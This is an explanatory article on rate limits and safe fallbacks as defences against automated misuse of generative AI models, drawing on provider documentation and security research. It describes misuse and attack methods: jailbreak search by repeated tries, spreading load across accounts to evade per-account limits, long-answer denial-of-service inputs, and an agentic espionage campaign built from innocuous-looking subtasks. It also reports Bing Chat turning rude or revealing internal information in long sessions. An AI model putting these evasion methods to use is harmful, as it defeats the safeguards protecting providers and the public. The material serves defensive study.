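# Rate limits and safe fallbacks as defences against automated misuse of generative AI

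## What are rate limits and fallbacks, and what misuse are they meant to stop?

Rate limits and safe fallbacks are two of the simpler defences against misuse of generative AI models, which write text, make images and operate software on request. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, a customer may send in a given time. A fallback is a safer output that replaces the system's normal answer when a request looks risky or the system cannot tell whether it is. It can be a fixed message, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it, normally uses both alongside other measures, such as training the model to refuse and banning customers who break the rules.

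A rate limit makes an attack that needs many requests slower and more expensive. A fallback limits the harm from a request that the system cannot judge. Which of the two can help against an attack therefore depends largely on how many requests the attack needs.

### How a program reaches a model

Most people use a generative model by typing in a chat window. Programs use an API, an interface through which software sends requests to the model directly. A developer opens an account with the provider and receives an API key, a long secret string that the program attaches to every request. The provider's server looks up the key, checks that the account is within its limits, passes the text to the model and sends back the answer. Providers usually charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word article is about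 2,000 tokens.

Misuse is automated when software sends the harmful requests. A few lines of code can send the same request all night with small changes. Plenty of honest customers also automate their requests, so the provider needs something besides volume to tell them apart from abusers. A shop that has a model sort ten thousand customer reviews overnight, for example, produces traffic much like a spammer's. API keys are not much help either, because they identify accounts rather than people. One person can hold several keys, and a thief can run up charges on a stolen one.

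Providers often use a classifier to judge what a request is for. This is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the request, the answer or both, and typically returns a score, which the provider compares with a threshold. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags as harmful, such as a chemistry teacher's question about chlorine. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through, perhaps because the attacker has disguised it as a routine one. Setting the threshold to flag requests on weaker suspicion reduces false negatives but increases false positives. How much a false positive affects the user depends on the fallback, since a somewhat weaker answer is still more useful to the teacher than a refusal.

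### Misuse by number of requests

Misuse on the smallest scale takes a single request. Someone who already has a working jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent) can get a dangerous answer by asking one question. A rate limit can't stop this without making the service unusable.

An attacker who doesn't have a jailbreak can use a program to search for one by trying different wordings, keeping those that come closest and varying them until something works. Each attempt uses a request, so a rate limit makes the search take longer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives attacks of this kind their own category in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In this category, "misuse enablement", the attacker tries to get round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. The capabilities that NIST lists for attackers include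 "query access", the ability to send requests to a model, which every customer has.

An attack run by an AI agent needs many requests, because an agent is a model working in a loop: it picks an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and picks the next action. Each step takes at least one request, and a break-in takes many steps. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a campaign run this way, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the decisive steps, while the AI did an estimated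 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, which ran from scanning a target to exploring its internal services, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second and corrected this a day later, on 14 November 2025. The correction matters for rate limits because a large business might send several requests a second, while thousands a second from one customer would stand out almost anywhere. Anthropic says it banned several accounts but not how many shared the load, so the rate per account, which a limit would normally act on, remains unknown.

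The content of the requests showed little sign of misuse. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked legitimate by itself. A safeguard that examined one request at a time would have had little reason to trigger a fallback. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to detection, and the company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, finds the same operating model in every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Attack frameworks that anyone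 can download now reproduce much of the software this requires.

Mass-producing spam or abusive images takes about one request per item, so an attacker who wants more items must send more requests. *AkiraBot*, an analysis by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a spam tool whose earliest files date from September 2024. The tool scraped text from the websites of small and medium-sized businesses and sent it to OpenAI's API, along with a message template and an instruction to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing copy. The model returned a pitch for a dubious search-engine-optimisation service that included a line or two about what the business did, and the tool posted it through the site's contact form or chat widget. Because every message was different, spam filters that look for repeated text had little to match. The tool's logs list more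 than 420,000 targeted domains, and those from January 2025 show that it had successfully spammed more than 80,000. OpenAI disabled the tool's API key after SentinelLABS contacted the company.

Even if the tool had written one message for each of the 420,000 sites during the 153 days from September to January, it would have averaged only about two requests a minute. The real traffic was surely burstier, because the operator could set how many sites the tool worked on at once. Still, a busy customer-service chatbot easily exceeds two requests a minute, so a cap low enough to cripple this spammer would also have hurt many ordinary customers. A classifier would not have found much in the individual requests either, because they asked for marketing messages.

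Copying a model also takes many requests. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and each training example is an answer that somebody had to request. The attacker may not ask for anything harmful, because a large number of ordinary answers is enough to train the copy.

Other attacks do damage through volume alone. A flood of requests can slow an AI service or shut it down, because AI systems run on expensive specialised hardware that is easy to overload. MITRE, a US non-profit, describes this in *Denial of AI Service*, an entry in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes a variant that uses large numbers of normal requests, which tie up capacity and run up the bill wherever somebody pays per use.

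The victim of misuse may be a customer whose key has been stolen. MITRE's ATLAS describes a 2024 case in which thieves used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models and set up a relay to pass the access on to other criminals. It reports that Sysdig, the security firm that discovered the scheme, put the worst-case cost to a victim at $46,000 a day for a single model. The thieves wanted access to the model, and the bill was a side effect. A cap helps the victim whatever the motive, because it limits how much a thief can spend before anyone notices.

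### The Bing Chat caps of 2023

Microsoft's early and very public cap on Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, had little to do with automated attackers. The preview opened with no limit on the length of conversations, and in some long ones the bot's replies turned strange or even rude, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Researchers and journalists also found that they could make it "emotional" or get it to reveal internal information, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023).

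On 17 February 2023 Microsoft limited Bing chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". A chat model processes the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so an odd exchange early on can affect later replies. After the fifth turn Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the conversation from the model's input.

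The daily cap was a plain rate limit, while the session cap worked more like a fallback. The session cap barely slowed anyone, since a user could clear the conversation and start again, up to ten full sessions a day. Microsoft had no reliable way to tell which long conversation was about to go wrong, so it replaced the sixth reply in all of them with a fixed prompt.

Microsoft argued that the cap would have little effect on users. It said the "vast majority" found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is of little use for judging the cap, because five turns make ten messages and Microsoft did not say what share of conversations ran past ten.

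Many users asked for longer chats back. Within days Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns a session and 60 a day, and attributed the original problem to "a handful of cases", as TipRanks reported. On 24 February it raised the daily cap to 100 and stopped counting ordinary searches towards it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). On 8 March it raised the caps to 10 a session and 120 a day. Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said that steady engineering progress had given the company the confidence to expand (Digital Trends, 2023). Microsoft later raised the caps to 15 and 150, three times their original levels. It was using them as a stopgap, to be loosened as the model improved.

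### Query limits in security guidance

The standard references on AI security all include limits on requests, though mostly as a defence against attacks unlike AkiraBot's. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, groups together three harms: denial of service, "denial of wallet" (running up a pay-per-use bill until it ruins whoever pays) and copying a model through its API. All three depend on an application that lets users run the model without restraint. Rate limits and user quotas are one of fifteen remedies on OWASP's list, along with size limits on inputs, timeouts for expensive requests and monitoring for unusual use. The list also includes "graceful degradation", which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load rather than letting all of it fail. This is similar to a safe fallback, except that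 it is a response to heavy load rather than to a suspicious request.

Every harm in the OWASP entry falls on whoever runs, owns or pays for the model. AkiraBot's victims were the owners of unrelated websites, while OpenAI was presumably paid for the requests. A paying customer who sends two spam messages a minute may never reach a limit designed to protect a provider's computers and revenue.

NIST briefly lists limits on user queries among several defences against model extraction, its term for attacks that query a model to recover information about its design or internal parameters. It warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can get round these defences, and advises using them with caution.

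The most detailed advice is in the July 2026 version of ATLAS. MITRE recommends limits by user, API key, customer organisation, device or some other verified identity. These should include short-term limits on rate, bursts and simultaneous requests, as well as quotas over longer periods. MITRE expects a modest benefit, in that the limits can increase the time and cost of extracting information from a model, refining a hostile input, checking that an attack works or overwhelming the service. It tells providers to watch for attackers who spread requests out, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials. It adds that the limits may do nothing against attacks that need few requests, or attacks run on an offline model, where no provider can count the requests.

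## How does a rate limiter for a generative model work, and what should it count?

A rate limiter is a small program that runs before the model does. It looks up how much the customer has sent recently, then passes the request on or rejects it. The check takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to generate an answer, so a provider can run it on every request. How well it works depends on how it measures "recently" and on what it counts.

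### The token bucket

Anthropic's API limits use the token bucket algorithm, according to its developer guide, *Rate limits*. The name is older than language models and its "tokens" are unrelated to text, so "credits" is a clearer word for them.

Each customer has a bucket that holds at most B credits. Credits accumulate at a steady rate r until the bucket is full. When a request arrives and the bucket holds at least one credit, the limiter removes one and passes the request to the model. Otherwise, it rejects the request. The limiter only has to store two numbers per customer, the balance and the time of the last update, because it can calculate the credits added since then when the next request arrives.

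The limiter accepts at most B + rT requests in any period of length T, because the bucket holds at most B credits at the start, at most rT more are added during the period, and each accepted request uses one. A customer can reach this maximum by waiting until the bucket is full and then sending requests as fast as the limiter accepts them.

If the limit is 60 requests a minute, r is one credit a second. With B = 60, a customer with a full bucket can send 60 requests at once and another 60 over the next minute, for a total of 120, twice the advertised limit. With B = 1, the total is 61. Over a whole day, the two buckets allow 86,460 and 86,401 requests, a difference of less than a tenth of a per cent. Bucket size therefore matters for bursts but hardly affects a program that runs for days, such as one searching for a jailbreak, which only r slows down.

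Suppose a program sends five requests a second. With B = 60, the balance falls by four credits a second, so the first 75 requests get through and the bucket is empty after 15 seconds. After that, four in five requests fail. With B = 1, four in five fail almost from the start.

A small bucket can also reject requests from legitimate programs, which often send them in bursts. A web page that needs ten answers when it loads would get one answer and nine errors with B = 1, although ten requests are well within a limit of 60 a minute. Anthropic warns its customers that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, and that a short burst can then trigger errors.

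The same algorithm can limit text. The bucket then holds, say, two million credits, and a request spends one for every token it contains.

### Fixed and sliding windows

A simpler method is to count requests in a fixed window, such as each ten minutes of the clock, and reset the count to zero when the next window begins. Its weakness is that a customer can exceed the intended rate by sending requests just before and just after a reset. Cloudflare's guide *Rate limiting* gives the example of a limit of ten requests per ten minutes, with windows starting at 12:00 and 12:10. A customer who sends ten requests at 12:09 and ten more at 12:11 gets all 20 through, because they fall in different windows.

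A sliding window closes this gap by counting the requests in the ten minutes before each new one, so the second batch is rejected. A token bucket with ten credits, refilling at one a minute, falls between the two and would let 12 requests through in those two minutes. But an exact sliding window has to store the time of every recent request, while a fixed window needs only a single counter.

Google uses both kinds of window for its Gemini models. Its daily request quota resets at midnight Pacific time, so a customer whose per-minute limits are high enough could use two days' quota in a few minutes around midnight. Its spending limit covers a rolling ten-minute window. If a provider sets all three methods to the same rate, they allow the same long-run average.

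### What providers count, and for whom

A request can contain a five-word question or a whole book, so counting requests alone is a poor way to measure the work they cause. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. It counts input and output separately because a model can read the whole input in one pass but needs another pass for every token it writes. A monthly cap limits total spending across all models. A customer who exceeds any one of these limits gets an error, even if they are well below the others.

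For most work, customers reach the token limits before the request limit. A customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier may send 4,000 requests per minute to Claude Opus 5.5 and receive 400,000 output tokens per minute, an average of 100 tokens per request at the full request rate. If each answer is about 2,000 tokens long, the customer reaches the output limit after about 200 requests.

Customers can also put more work into each request. OpenAI advises combining several tasks in one request when customers have reached their request limit but still have tokens available. Anthropic accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests from customers who can wait for the answers, and separately limits the number of requests in the queue.

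Anthropic and OpenAI count long answers differently. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the customer's maximum length. OpenAI counts a request against the limit in advance, using the larger of that maximum and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. A customer who sets a generous maximum at OpenAI therefore uses up allowance on text that the model may never produce. At Anthropic, a long answer can start before its length counts towards the limit.

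Anthropic's limit on input tokens excludes cached input, which is text that the provider has already processed and stored, such as long instructions that a program sends with every request. If 80 per cent of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of two million tokens a minute lets through ten million, and at 95 per cent it lets through 40 million. This is a sensible way to manage computing capacity, since cached text takes much less computation. It also loosens the limit for AI agents, harmful or not, because an agent typically resends the whole history of its task at each step.

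Anthropic applies its limits to the organisation, meaning the customer's whole account, so a customer cannot get a larger allowance by creating more API keys. Google counts by project, which has the same effect, and OpenAI counts by organisation and project. An Anthropic customer can also divide its account into workspaces and give each a lower limit. An organisation limited to 40,000 input tokens a minute might hold one workspace to 30,000, which leaves 10,000 for the others if a program in that workspace goes wrong or somebody steals its key.

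None of these limits applies to individual users of a customer's app. OpenAI leaves per-user limits to the app's developer, and advises capping each user's daily, weekly or monthly use to protect against "automated and high-volume misuse". It suggests a hard cut-off or a manual review for users who exceed the cap. It also advises developers to consider offering bulk processing and automated social media posting only to trusted customers.

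A program that exceeds a limit receives error 429, the web's standard code for "too many requests". The error usually comes with the number of seconds to wait before retrying, and at Anthropic any earlier attempt fails. At OpenAI, failed attempts count towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a request can keep itself locked out. OpenAI recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, which stops many programs from retrying at once.

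Waiting a few seconds doesn't help a customer who has reached a spending limit. Anthropic's error for its monthly cap gives no retry time, because access returns only at the start of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. OpenAI has separate error codes for the spending limits of an organisation and a project. Both companies report the remaining allowance in their response headers. Honest developers need this information to avoid errors, but an attacker's program can use it to stay just below the limit.

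### Current limits for Claude, GPT and Gemini

The table gives Anthropic's standard limits in late November 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and for its stronger Fable 5 models. The spending cap covers a customer's combined use of all models.

| Tier | Model | Requests a minute | Uncached input tokens a minute | Output tokens a minute | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | Opus 5.5 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
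| Start | Fable 5 | 4,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | $500 |
| Build | Opus 5.5 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Build | Fable 5 | 10,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | Opus 5.5 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Scale | Fable 5 | 13,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 |

New organisations, and those with little history, may start in an Evaluation tier with lower limits than these. Anthropic says the lower limits help it prevent fraud and abuse, and it raises them automatically as a customer builds up a history. It says its limits in general are also meant to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and protect customers from accidental overspending.

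From Start to Scale, the request limit for Opus 5.5 roughly triples, the token limits rise fivefold, and the spending cap rises 400-fold. Over a month, the spending cap is by far the tightest of these limits for a small customer. If output tokens cost $10 per million, a customer who generated 400,000 tokens a minute would spend $4 a minute and reach the $500 cap in about two hours.

OpenAI also has three paid tiers, and customers move up automatically as their total purchases grow. For the GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists per-minute limits of 5,000 requests and one million tokens in the Build tier, 10,000 requests and four million tokens in Launch, and 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens in Grow. The smallest first purchase is $5, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*. *OpenAI Billing Explained*, a guide from the payments company Dodo Payments,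 puts the thresholds for the three tiers at $5, $100 and $500.

These limits are far above what a spam tool like AkiraBot needs. If each message took a thousand tokens in total, a Build customer could generate one for each of AkiraBot's 420,000 target websites in seven hours without exceeding the per-minute limits. The bill or a monthly limit might stop the customer sooner.

OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic can grow, so a customer whose traffic rises too suddenly can receive an error even while staying within the per-minute limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that traffic above one million input tokens a minute should rise by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to 40 million takes more than two hours. This gives the company time to add capacity. It would also slow down a thief who suddenly put a stolen key to heavy use, though it would delay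 a patient attacker by only those two hours.

Google shows developers the limits for each model in their own accounts, but it publishes its rules on spending. In July 2026 it limited customers in its first paid tier to $10 per ten minutes and $250 a month, and those in the second tier to $200 and $2,000. A program spending at the maximum rate would reach the monthly cap in a little over four hours in the first tier and in under two hours in the second. Google says the ten-minute limit is meant to protect customers from unexpected charges, and applies it according to their billing history.

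New Gemini accounts begin on a free tier, and Google moves paying customers up according to spending and account age. The second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, and the third requires $1,000 and 30 days. The wait barely affects an honest customer, but it hinders someone using a stolen credit card, because the card's owner may notice the charges before the higher limits arrive.

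### Requests that take very long to answer

A limit on the number of requests works best when each request costs the provider about the same. When models reason at length before they answer, the cost varies enormously, even between questions of the same size.

Long answers also tie up memory. While a model writes, the server stores intermediate results for the input and every token written so far in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model. If the model writes at a steady speed, the memory used for an answer of n tokens, added up over the time it takes to write, is 1 + 2 + ... + n, or about n²/2. By this measure, sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens use 8 million units, and a single answer of 16,000 tokens uses 128 million, or sixteen times as much. A limit on output tokens counts the two loads as equal, while a limit on requests counts the long answer as only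 a sixteenth of the load of the short ones.

Attackers can overload a model without exceeding a limit on requests by sending inputs that push it into very long answers. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on a server with four consumer graphics cards, and sent it 100 such inputs at ten a minute, which they took to be a typical commercial limit. Each input kept the server busy for around four minutes, so a backlog built up quickly. After the 80th input the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Across their tests, they report that throughput fell to as little as 1 per cent of normal and response times rose up to a hundredfold.

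Claude's Start tier now allows many times more than ten requests a minute, but commercial providers also have far more hardware than four old graphics cards. Li and colleagues ran their overload tests only on private servers, and used commercial services only to search for inputs that produce long answers. In the test with the graphics cards, they ran the model with a general-purpose software library rather than a system designed to serve many users at once.

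How much long answers delay other users depends heavily on the serving software. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that long answers by themselves barely delay other users on vLLM, a popular, modern open-source serving system. vLLM updates its list of running requests after every step, so a waiting request can start as soon as another finishes, and short requests don't have to wait for long ones. Even when an attacker sent half to three quarters of all requests, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for the first token of their answers, and later tokens arrived about 7 per cent more slowly.

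Wang and colleagues then designed an attack on the memory that all requests on a server share. Once the memory is full, new requests have to wait, and the system suspends running requests, which it later has to reload or partly recompute. On one GPU, the attack raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11 seconds with a small Qwen model, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with a somewhat larger Gemma model.

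The attack on the Qwen model took 180 requests and cost $0.75 at typical API prices. An older attack that the researchers ran for comparison took 4,613 requests and cost $1.18. A limiter that only counted requests would have been far more likely to stop the older attack, even though that attack did not make other users wait longer than usual.

Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of per-user limits, but they argue that if an attacker spreads the attack over several accounts, a limit on each account slows only one part of it. When they ran the model across eight GPUs, the server had enough spare memory to neutralise an attack of the same strength.

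Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested per-user limits in *Chatter Attack*. Their inputs made a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters write up to 31.5 times as much as usual on school mathematics problems, about 13,300 tokens instead of 420. To compare defences, they simulated a service on one GPU and sent it a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. A tenth of the requests came from an attacker with 20 accounts, and the rest came from 200 ordinary accounts. The per-user limits used token buckets that allowed each account 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute. The researchers measured how far the server had fallen behind by tracking how many requests it was working on at once.

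| Defence tested by Miao and colleagues | Requests running at once |
|---|---:|
| No attack | 2.2 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 |
| Per-user rate limits | 16.4 |
| $5 spending cap, attacker on one account | 13.2 |
| $5 spending cap, attacker rotating accounts | 15.6 |
| Answers capped at 8,192 tokens | 6.2 |
| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 |

The per-user limits achieved so little because the attack's traffic per account was low. The attacker sent about two requests a minute in total. Spread evenly over 20 accounts, that is one request per account every ten minutes, when the limit allowed 200. The token limit was not much closer to stopping the attack. Each request produced 10,000 to 15,000 output tokens, so the attack produced 20,000 to 30,000 tokens a minute. This would have broken the limit on a single account, but over 20 accounts it averages only 1,000 to 1,500 each.

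The harm to other users was small, however. The average wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, and the model generated text about a quarter more slowly. Miao and colleagues also ran their model on vLLM, so their result fits well with the finding that long answers alone don't delay other users much. The larger harm is to whoever pays for the computing. That is the provider if the service is free or has a flat price, and the attacker if the service charges per token, unless the attacker is using somebody else's key.

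The effect on large commercial models is also weaker. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the attack made answers to three sets of difficult tasks 2.5 to 3.2 times as long. It lengthened answers to the school mathematics problems more, from 240 to 2,860 tokens.

Limits on output tokens already remove much of the advantage of long answers. A Start customer who requests 15,000-token answers from Claude Opus 5.5 reaches the output limit at about 27 answers a minute, although the request limit would allow 4,000. The provider must still supply the extra memory that long answers occupy.

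### Limits on length, computing time and cost

The most direct remedy is to cap the length of each answer. In the Chatter Attack test, a cap of 8,192 tokens worked much better than the per-user limits, although the server still had nearly three times as many requests running as normal. Caps were much less effective in the ThinkTrap test. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed markedly at 256. Only a cap of 128 tokens, fewer than a hundred words, kept it stable, and Li and colleagues consider that too short for a usable service. The slower hardware and software in their test probably explain much of the gap between the two results.

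Even a cap of 8,192 tokens is probably too low for some legitimate tasks. Without any attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 5,980 tokens on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and some of those tasks likely needed far more than the average. If the cap cuts a reasoning model off before it reaches its conclusion, the customer pays for thousands of tokens and gets no answer.

A provider can instead limit how long a request may run before others get a turn. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that let each request write a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and then sent it to the back of the queue. On a larger server with eight AI processors, this protected the service from a single attacker. But long mathematical and planning tasks became much slower, because a 10,000-token answer would have to queue about ten times. The researchers also expect the queue to clog if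 several attackers send long requests at once.

Miao and colleagues found that stopping suspicious answers partway made an attack worse. Their rule ended an answer when it grew too long or contained too many expressions of doubt, but new attack requests immediately took up the freed capacity, and the number running rose from 17.4 to 26. Such a rule could also cut off answers to honest users, because a model working on a hard problem often doubts and corrects itself.

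A rate limiter could also count memory. Wang and colleagues suggest capping each customer's share of the server's memory so that no single customer can fill it, and applying the cap to the person or company behind the accounts rather than to each account. This would most affect customers who work with long documents, because their requests need the most memory even when the answers are short.

A spending limit doesn't block an answer just because it is long. Under Google's limit of $10 per ten minutes, and at the same illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a customer could buy 500 answers of 2,000 tokens or 66 of 15,000. A long task can finish if the customer doesn't start too many at once. A customer who does reach the limit can spend again within minutes because the window is rolling, while a monthly cap can cut off a legitimate business for weeks.

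A cost limit protects the provider better when its prices reflect the real costs. A flat price per token doesn't account for the memory that builds up during a long answer. Providers can correct for this by setting higher prices or separate limits for long requests. OpenAI already has separate rate limits for very long inputs on some models.

A cost limit low enough to stop an attacker quickly also stops honest users after little use. In the Chatter Attack test, the $5 cap per account covered about 100,000 output tokens, or seven to ten of the attacker's long answers. At the same price, an honest customer on a $5 trial could complete about 17 command-line tasks of average length before reaching the limit.

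## How much does a rate limit slow an attacker who must try many times?

The delay a rate limit adds to a jailbreak search depends on how many tries the search needs. In published tests, that number ranges from one to hundreds of thousands.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, whatever the earlier results. The attacker then needs 1/p tries on average. The chance that N tries all fail is (1 - p)^N, so the chance of at least one success within N tries is 1 - (1 - p)^N. If one try in a thousand works, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries and a 95 per cent chance within 3,000.

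An attacker who sends r tries a minute from each of k accounts needs N/(rk) minutes to make N tries. At ten a minute from one account, 3,000 tries take five hours. Halving the limit doubles the average time to succeed, and so does a better safeguard that halves each try's chance of success. The two effects multiply, so a limit adds the most time when the safeguard is already strong.

Real tries rarely fit these assumptions. Some only repeat earlier ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that a hundred tries in one of their experiments amounted to a single try, because they had kept the prompt the same and switched off the randomness in the model's answers, and they had to rerun the experiment. Some attack programs learn from their failures, so later tries are more likely to succeed than early ones. The provider may also ban the account before the search ends.

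The probability of success also varies a lot between harmful requests. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 10 per cent chance per try and the other half have a 0.01 per cent chance. Only about half of the requests would succeed within 100 tries each, because nearly all of the harder ones would still fail. If every request instead had the average chance of about 5 per cent per try, more than 99 per cent would succeed.

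Zhang and colleagues tried each of 100 harmful requests 100 times on a small open model. A classifier stopped 95.6 per cent of the tries, and the ones that succeeded were all for the same 10 requests. If they had been spread evenly, almost every request would have succeeded at least once. A second defence, in which the model itself judged each request before answering, stopped 99.8 per cent of the tries, but 12 requests still succeeded at least once. Its few failures were spread across different requests, partly because the model made a new and somewhat random judgement each time. The share of single tries that a safeguard stops is therefore a poor guide to how well it will withstand a program that keeps trying.

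### How success grows with the number of tries

The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers' program repeatedly sent the same harmful request with random changes, for example to the capitalisation, until another model judged an answer harmful. It did not use failed tries to choose later changes. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests, with up to 10,000 tries at each. They checked the apparent successes by hand, and counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

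With 10,000 tries, the program succeeded on 89 per cent of the requests to GPT-4o, 78 per cent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 per cent to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without changes, had worked on 0.6 per cent of the requests to Claude and none of those to Gemini. Most of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 tries. With 100 tries, the attack on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

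With 500 tries, randomly changing the text produced 3.5 to 22 times as many successes as resending the original, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted the results for many models. If S is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded after N tries, then -log S = aN^(-b), where a and b are constants for each model. Using the first 1,000 tries on text, they could predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

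A rate limit is a weak defence against this method, because the success rate falls much more slowly than the number of tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 78 per cent after 10,000 tries and 41 per cent after 100, so a limit a hundred times stricter would only have roughly halved the attacker's successes in a given time. Combining the method with another jailbreak cut the number of tries needed for a 74 per cent success rate from 6,000 to 274. To offset that, a provider would have had to lower its limit about 22-fold.

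The success rate grows slowly even though the chance that all N tries at a request fail, (1 - p)^N, shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Best-of-N data and found that each request did follow the exponential formula. The power law appears only in the average, because the attack succeeds on easy requests early and later progress depends on harder and harder ones. A proof in the paper shows that a power law with exponent b requires a specific distribution of very hard requests, with the number at success probability p proportional to p^(b - 1) near p = 0. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had no such group of very hard requests. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed tries, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

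*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a forecasting method. The method uses a small number of tries per request to estimate how p varies across requests, and calculates an exponent α from that variation. The share of requests for which no try has succeeded falls roughly in proportion to N^(-α). If α is 0.3, ten times as many tries cut that share by about half. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

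They also found that the attack that works best on a single try isn't always the best over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text were less successful than a more sophisticated attack at first, but more successful by the fifteenth try. A provider that tests its safeguards with only one try per request could focus on the wrong attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the growth is a clean power law. In tests on five open models, the exponent rose slowly with the number of tries, so the number of prompts still unbroken fell faster than a fixed exponent predicts. Most of these tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an API customer cannot do, but a check with ordinary changes to the text gave a similar pattern. The Best-of-N forecasts were also consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. A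 provider that extrapolates from a short test may therefore underestimate how often a patient attacker will succeed.

Newer models vary widely in how many tries they withstand. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on more than 75 per cent of test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques on each model. They found 63 universal jailbreaks (one in 16 tries) on Grok 4.5 and 18 (one in 56) on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated that finding one cost an average of $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

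The researchers found no jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true success rate were 0.3 per cent, a run of 1,000 failures would still happen about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a jailbreak that a few hundred more tries would find. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which seem to be the main remaining problem for the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from programs that adjusted their attempts as they went.

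### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an especially powerful adaptive attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026). AISI used it against two of the strongest safeguards then in service: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screened Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations for biological misuse, and the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. People had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak. For the new attack, the attacker needed to know only whether the classifier had flagged each request.

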